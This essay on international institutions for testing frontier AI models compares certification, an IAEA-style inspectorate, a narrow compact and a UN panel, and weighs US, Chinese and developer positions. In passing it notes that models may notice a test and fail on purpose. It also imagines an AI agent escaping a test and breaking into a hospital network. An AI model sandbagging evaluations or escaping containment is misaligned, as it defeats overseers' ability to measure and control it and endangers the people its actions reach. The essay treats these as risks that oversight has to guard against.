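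Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation in 2023. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that it would certify jurisdictions, not individual companies or data centres. Participating countries would refuse to import goods produced using AI from an uncertified country.

An auditor of AI regulators would ask whether they can demand an unreleased model, whether their testers are good at drawing out a model's full capabilities, and whether they have ever stopped a release. It could do most of this from files and interviews, perhaps repeating one or two tests at the regulator's laboratory. It would never need to hold a model's weights. This is a considerable advantage, because an organisation that kept every developer's weights would be a major target for intelligence services. An audit today would probably fault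 the United States because its civilian testing centre has no authority to stop a release.

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that any standard would be only a suggestion if compliance were voluntary. Its example of enforcement is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. A country that falls far short can be put on a blacklist, which makes foreign banks wary of dealing with it. This threat persuaded many governments to pass laws, but some hardly used them, so in 2013 the task force also began to assess whether the laws worked. An AI auditor should assess effectiveness from the start, since a government could easily create a testing institute and then ignore its findings.

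Certification can also spread one regulator's mistake. The US Federal Aviation Administration approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, after Boeing employees had done much of the checking on the agency's behalf. Other regulators relied largely on that approval. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, in March 2019, and the United States did so two days later. European officials then examined the redesigned aircraft themselves before letting it fly again.

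That failure closely resembles the present arrangement in AI, where a similar mistake would be harder to correct. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service, each with a registration number, and regulators could ground them all. If a country wrongly certified an open-weight model, nobody could find all the copies.

### An agency with inspectors

Belfield's International AI Agency would go further than certification, checking companies and data centres as well as governments. Like the IAEA, it would develop safety standards, monitor and inspect, and promote research and access to the technology. Promoting research and access would give countries without a frontier developer a reason to join.

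National regulators would apply the rules at first. A developer would have to notify its government before starting an unusually large training run. Later it might also have to submit a risk assessment or obtain approval. It would have to protect the model's weights from theft, account for how it used its chips, and let independent testers examine the model during training and before release. The agency would make these rules consistent across countries and check that governments enforced them, eventually by sending auditors into data centres.

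Belfield describes a way to check chips without learning what they are computing. An auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. If one doesn't answer in time, it may be busy with a training run that the company hasn't declared. If a company secretly uses 1% of the chips in a data centre and the auditor challenges 300 of the data centre's chips at random, the chance of catching at least one in secret use is about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But the auditor can only challenge chips it knows about, so the method would miss a secret data centre.

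An international evaluator could miss what it isn't shown, as nuclear inspectors once did. Countries declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras. The inspectors aim to detect the loss of enough material for a bomb in time for other governments to respond. For plutonium, the agency sets that amount at 8 kilograms. Iraq declared its material and admitted the inspectors throughout the 1980s, but after the Gulf War of 1991 the inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at a site they regularly visited. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but each country chooses whether to sign it.

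Samples that International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors took in North Korea in 1992 suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused the inspectors access to two sites, and the agency reported the country to the UN Security Council. After a decade of negotiation, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required it to accept inspections, in 2003. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Better detection would not have helped, because North Korea was willing to bear any consequence that other governments were willing to impose.

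Belfield replies to critics who call the IAEA a failure that it is remarkably successful by most assessments and that 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it. This is fair for the system as a whole, since most countries that accepted inspections never built a bomb, though many probably never wanted one.

The objection that software is too intangible to inspect is more serious. Belfield replies that training is physical even if the finished model isn't, because it takes huge data centres full of scarce chips. Many steps in making those chips depend on one to three companies, while the goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This is a good argument for monitoring training runs, but it doesn't help once a model exists, because a thief can copy the weights onto a few disks and run them elsewhere with far fewer chips than training required.

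The amount of computing power that inspectors would need to watch for also keeps shrinking. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites estimates that the amount needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If the same had been true of plutonium, the 8 kilograms needed for a bomb would have fallen to 80 grams within four years, and inspectors would soon have been unable to rely on weighing it. Belfield concedes that his scenarios would be much less compelling if better training methods reduced the importance of computing power. He used 10²⁶ operations as the reference point for extra scrutiny, so his plan has the same gap as California's law. Models are also harder to measure than plutonium because they may notice a test and fail on purpose.

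Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries that follow the agency's rules could import the most advanced AI chips. This penalty is stronger than any ICAO has. But chips a country has already bought would keep working, and the threat means little to a country that can make its own.

Belfield expected the agency to take years or decades to build, and the IAEA's history supports that. Its statute came into force in 1957, but its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Inspectors waited 40 years for the wider access they had needed in Iraq. The table compares Belfield's five phases with what has happened since he wrote.

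| Phase in Belfield's plan | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| National institutes test the next generation of models | Several do |
| The International Network shares information and methods | Joint tests and a first guide |
| International summits agree on safeguards and thresholds | No shared threshold |
| Monitoring of whether companies and states comply | No international body has this job |
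| Trial audits of data centres | No international body has this job |

The plan has stalled at the first phase that requires governments to agree on how much risk is too much.

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, wants a compact rather than a new agency. The compact would cover only cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website. Developers would test frontier models for these dangers before release and report serious incidents within about 72 hours. Some tests would stay classified, and scientists would standardise the rest for open use. Sundeep Waslekar, the group's president, says the compact should not become centralised global regulation.

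The short list should make agreement easier, though including mass manipulation is questionable because OpenAI has removed persuasion from its own framework. The definition of a frontier model needs more work. The compact would cover only models that are trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations and whose abilities are well beyond the previous state of the art. An efficiently trained model could use too little compute to be covered. A second model that only matched Mythos Preview would also be excluded, although it would be just as useful to a criminal.

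### A panel that reports but does not test

The UN created its scientific panel on AI in August 2025, and the panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms. The panel and the Global Dialogue are meant to provide scientific advice and help countries share good practice, make their rules compatible and report on major incidents, according to UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*. The panel can reach countries that the other designs leave out. A 2024 UN report found that 118 countries belonged to none of the major AI governance initiatives, and that only seven, all rich, belonged to all of them.

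A panel needs no access to unreleased models, so developers have little reason to oppose it. Without that access, however, it will often learn about a dangerous ability after the public does. It could still compare tests from different countries and tell governments which ones predict real harm, a useful task that no institute is well placed to do. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warns that the limited research on advanced AI and attempts to politicise the work would make this difficult.

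The best-known model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It assesses published research, and governments approve its main summaries line by line, which makes the findings hard for them to disown. But each full round of reports takes five to seven years, and the findings don't require any government to reduce its emissions.

The scientists who advise governments on the ozone layer have had more effect because their reports inform decisions under a binding treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a two-thirds majority of members can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member without a new round of ratification. Governments have used this power repeatedly as the science improved. An AI agreement could borrow the procedure by fixing the list of harms in the treaty and letting a large majority of members update the thresholds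 after each scientific report, though someone else would still need to run the tests.

### One model under two designs

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, uses it internally for two months and then wants to sell it worldwide. Countries have agreed on a minimum standard for biological risk, which requires developers to add safeguards if a model raises novices' success at a dangerous laboratory task by at least 25 percentage points. This model actually raises it by 30 points, but a trial large enough to show this takes eight weeks.

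| Stage | Network with mutual recognition | Inspectorate on Belfield's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | No outsider has to know | The developer notifies its regulator and submits a risk assessment, which the agency can check |
| During training | No outside test | Testers examine a partly trained version and see its biology scores rising |
| Internal use | No outside test unless national law requires one | Testers start the trial on a nearly finished version |
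| Before release | The home institute has the model for ten working days | The trial is complete and shows 30 points |
| At release | The model goes on sale without the extra safeguards | The developer must add safeguards first |

The network fails here because its testers have only ten working days. They are as good as the agency's, but in that time they can only run question sets and look up the trial of the previous model, which showed a rise of 22 points. The other countries accept the result, as they promised. Six weeks later the full trial shows a rise of 30 points, and the developer adds safeguards to the version it runs on its own servers. If it has already published the weights, the safeguards come too late. The network could avoid this by requiring access to models before developers use them internally, but then its members would need national laws much like the ones Belfield proposes.

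Early testing also has drawbacks for developers. If a test of the partly trained model gives a false alarm, a developer that pauses for two weeks on a training run costing $5 million a day loses $70 million. Developers would also have to show outsiders their plans and unfinished models, and any leak would help competitors.

The two designs differ much less if the developer's home government wants the model on the market and supports the developer's refusal to add safeguards. Members of the network could keep the model out of their own countries, but an attacker could use it from the developer's country. The agency could report the violation, and members could stop selling that country new chips, but the data centre would keep running on its existing chips and the model would probably go on sale anyway.

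Suppose a more efficient rival trains an equally capable model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is below Belfield's reference point, so the rival wouldn't have to notify anyone before training. Under his proposal, independent testers would still examine the model before release, but they might again have only ten days. If the rival never releases the model and uses it only to speed up its own research, neither design guarantees that anyone outside the company will test it.

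## Would the United States, China and the developers accept it?

An outside evaluator can test an unreleased model only if the developer lets it in or the developer's government insists. The US and Chinese governments matter far more here than the rest. According to Brookings, the UN's scientific panel estimated that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%.

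### What Washington has refused

The June 2026 executive order that set up voluntary testing in the United States expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The administration is unlikely to give an international body a power it won't claim for itself. Yet ten days after the order, it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so it is willing to stop a release. It seems to object to binding itself in advance, and probably objects even more to letting other countries decide.

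President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI when world leaders met at the UN in September, as Aguirre (2026) recounts in *Statement*. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. The United States signed neither of the autumn declarations. It had also declined to sign the declaration at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Britain refused that text too but has since signed the Paris Call, so a refusal needn't be permanent.

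American officials are friendlier to the International Network. The US testing centre, CAISI, founded the network and hosted its San Diego meeting. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will keep advocating for US interests there. NIST also notes that the consensus in San Diego reflects many of CAISI's existing efforts. The United States has therefore accepted common methods that were already close to its own, and it is unclear whether it would accept a method it disliked.

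Washington also prefers coalitions it leads. Its Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure supplies of chips and rare earths, had 24 signatories by the end of June, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands. A similar coalition for evaluation might suit the administration, though China would not be in it. A formal treaty would need votes from 67 of the 100 senators. A president can make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but the next president can drop it.

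### China's frameworks and its diplomacy

Chinese technical documents resemble Western ones more than the diplomacy suggests. According to the opinion piece on GCSP's website, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has a framework with a separate tier for advanced systems trained with around 10²⁶ operations. California uses the same figure. The piece adds that TC260's standards point towards testing before release and that Chinese frameworks require rapid reporting of serious incidents.

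Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, went into more detail in a framework it published with the safety organisation Concordia AI in 2025. It calls for tests of extreme risks before release and sorts the results into three zones. A model in the green zone needs only routine monitoring. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and crossing a "red line" means suspending development or deployment. A minimum standard shared between countries would probably be close to the yellow line, since American companies also respond to their lower thresholds with safeguards.

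Neither document reveals much about what Chinese companies will do. The Shanghai framework is voluntary, so a commercial developer such as DeepSeek can ignore it. Experts at a discussion Brookings hosted in July disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers will need to see evidence of human-level AI before they take catastrophic risks seriously, or whether this year's American releases have already begun to change their minds.

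China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. Its foreign ministry repeated this in September when a reporter asked whether talks with Washington would be enough (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). The UN would give poor countries a seat that the ten-member International Network doesn't offer them. The United States also has less influence there.

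China is also building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it a year later. Its headquarters would be in Shanghai. Brookings reports that it attracted no Western countries and few African ones, and that speakers at the July discussion saw it more as an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. It has been presented as a way to spread AI skills and close an "intelligence gap" between countries, which is different from deciding when a model is too dangerous.

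A less noticed Chinese proposal deals more directly with evaluation. In Geneva in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and testing capacity. The International Network is doing something similar without China. The two efforts could produce incompatible tests, and some experts at the Brookings discussion expected the United States and China to split over standards for AI agents. But both countries already vote in the ISO and IEC committee on AI, so they have at least one place where they could agree on definitions and report formats.

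### What became of the protocol on terrorists

According to the piece on GCSP's website, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on CNBC in May 2026 that the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep the strongest models from terrorists and other rogue actors. But the Chinese account of that month's summit, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), described only an agreement to talk.

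| 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| May | A protocol to keep advanced models from terrorists | A dialogue between the two governments |
| September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents | The same |
| November, before the Shenzhen summit | Talks expected to cover testing before release | Public summary doesn't list testing |

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the September announcements side by side. They mention a dialogue and a channel but not a protocol. The May promise seems to have become broader and vaguer. No public text shows which models the protocol would have covered or what either government would have had to do.

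The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The link to trade gave AI senior attention, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the dialogue. The United States had kept its chip export controls out of its proposal for incident alerts, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. This made agreement easier but did not address China's main grievance.

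EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would qualify or what should follow an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, officials in Washington would have to decide within hours whether to tell Beijing. A written rule for that decision could become the two countries' first shared alert threshold.

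On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two governments to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After the Shenzhen summit, he instead announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Bessent insisted that competition wouldn't affect this agreement. He may be right, because keeping a human in command doesn't slow down any lab the way a testing standard might.

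In the same interview he called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That week the Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. In September Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). An official who believes this will see any delay to an American model as very harmful unless China delays its models too.

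The suspicion is mutual. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage, and that they expected tighter controls, which did follow. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the developers have signed

The leading developers have now had several chances to sign commitments, and their choices don't simply reflect how careful each company is.

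| Developer | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU Code of Practice | White House Accord, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |

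Google and Meta don't appear to have explained why they stayed out of the Paris Call. They probably didn't find it too strict, because both had accepted the Seoul commitments, which called for a halt past a certain threshold. Loyalty to Washington can't fully explain their absence either, since three other American companies signed. The declaration remains open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), so either company could still join.

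The developers' reactions to the EU Code in 2025 are the best clue to what they would resist. Google signed but complained about "steps that slow approvals" and "requirements that expose trade secrets" (Newsio's *Big Tech split Google to sign EU's AI guidelines despite Meta snub* (2025)). Brussels Signal's *Unlike Meta, Google signs EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign and that its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, attacked the Code as overreach. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against an American standards body, which suggests that Meta doesn't object only to EU rules. Google may care more about who writes the standard, because Demis Hassabis wants a US-led body first and an international standard later.

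Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the UN Security Council in September for common standards for testing models. They probably mean it, and a common standard would also bind their competitors. But none of the texts in the table requires a company to accept an outside evaluator's verdict on whether it may release a model. A developer's support will be easier to judge once a draft standard exists that would have delayed one of its own products.

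No Chinese developer is on Government.nl's list of signatories to the Paris Call, although Zhipu.ai signed in Seoul. Participants in the Brookings discussion said Chinese companies are moving from full openness towards staged releases for commercial reasons. This could make testing before release easier to introduce, because a company that already plans a limited release could give testers access at that stage.

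### Letting testers in

Even a willing developer has good reasons to limit an international evaluator's access. The first is to protect trade secrets. To judge whether a test showed a model's full ability, an evaluator may need to know how the developer trained the model and which tools it works best with, and competitors would pay a great deal for that information.

One remedy is to separate what companies should publish from what they should show only to institutions and evaluators, as the experts at Brookings suggested. An agreement could go further and let the evaluator tell other governments only whether the model had crossed the threshold. But under a threshold of 25 points, a model that raises novices' success by 24 points would then look the same as one that raises it by 3, and governments would have no warning that the next version was likely to cross it. Reporting results in broad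 bands would give them some warning without revealing much about how the developer trained the model.

Theft of the model's weights is a greater danger. Testers can avoid moving the weights by working through the company's programming interface or on its premises. But the company may then see the test questions, and a dishonest company could answer them with a weaker model.

A secure site that neither side fully controls would protect both the weights and the test questions. Its operators could also limit how fast data leaves the building. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At half a megabyte a second, copying it out would take about 23 days, which is longer than most outside tests have lasted. The same limit would barely slow the model's written answers. It wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk, so the site would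 still need guards, searches and staff whom several governments trust.

Some tests depend on government secrets. A serious test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon requires knowledge that nuclear-armed states are not allowed to share, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them to help other countries get nuclear weapons. The IAEA has dealt with this by giving weapons-design questions to experts from countries that already have such weapons. An AI evaluator could do the same, but most member countries would then have to trust experts from a few powerful states.

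Open substitutes for the classified tests could reduce that dependence. If an open test ranked five older models in the same order as the classified test, the match would probably not be luck, because there are 120 possible orders. Other countries would have some reason to rely on the open test. But they would still have to believe the cleared testers about the classified ranking, and a developer might train its next model to do badly on the open test.

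The hardest obstacle is distrust of the inspectors. American officials will assume that a Chinese inspector at OpenAI reports to Chinese intelligence, and Beijing will assume the same about an American at Alibaba. The IAEA lets countries reject individual inspectors, which makes inspections easier to accept, but countries can abuse this right. In 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors.

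The United States and China could begin without inspectors by each running an agreed set of tasks on the same open-weight model at home, then exchanging scores. With 200 tasks and a true success rate of 40%, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 5 percentage points. A gap of 15 points would strongly suggest that the two teams were running different tests. Neither side would reveal anything about its own best models, so the exercise would fit the limited technical exchanges that Kyle Chan of Brookings considers a realistic start, according to EconoTimes. But because it leaves those models out, it would show only that the other side can run the test properly, not that it does so on the models it keeps private.

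### What the others could do without them

Other governments can act without waiting for the United States and China. Their strongest tool is control over access to their markets, and Aguirre wants every country to shut out companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. How much this achieves depends on what developers do in the rest of the world.

Suppose a new model would earn $1 billion a month worldwide, 30% of it in a coalition of countries that require a three-month test before release.

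| Developer's choice (invented example) | Income lost in the first year |
|---|---|
| Wait for the test everywhere | $3 billion |
| Release elsewhere at once and wait only in the coalition | $0.9 billion |
| Release elsewhere and stay out of the coalition | $3.6 billion |

The developer would choose the second option. The coalition's hospitals and banks would avoid buying an untested model, but a criminal could use it against them from abroad during those three months. To prevent this, the coalition could admit only developers that had waited everywhere. Waiting would then cost the developer less than leaving the coalition's market, but only because the coalition accounts for more than a quarter of its income. If that share were 20%, leaving would cost $2.4 billion, less than waiting, and the developer would leave.

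The US government would probably treat such a condition as an attack on American companies, and it can cut off the supply of models, as it did in June. Many countries in Pax Silica already want reassurance that they will keep access to American models, according to Brookings. Some companies are turning to Chinese models where American ones are harder to get or more expensive. A coalition that demanded too much could push its own businesses towards downloadable models that no outsider had tested.

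Public purchasing is gentler and quicker. A health ministry can refuse to buy a model without an independent test result, usually without needing a new law. If twenty governments wrote the same requirement into their contracts, a developer could satisfy them all with one test. The requirement wouldn't cover sales to private customers, so a company might prepare a special version for governments and sell a riskier one to everyone else. Purchasing rules can also discourage developers from restricting how their products are used. A US presidential memorandum of June 5 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

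Shared testing requires the least permission. Members of a coalition can examine any open-weight model once its developer publishes it, including Chinese models whose developers have signed no agreement, and they can test the public versions of closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute already gets early access to some American models, and a coalition could help pay for the large biology trials that no single institute seems ready to fund. But if an American or Chinese developer keeps its best model for internal use and refuses access, the coalition cannot test it.

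The coalition could at least have a tested standard ready for when the great powers want one. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes to broker a global AI agreement while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The United States and China are both G20 members. Standards sometimes influence countries that never sign them. The United States stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, but in 2014 it decided to stop using them outside the Korean peninsula. President Trump cancelled that policy in 2020.
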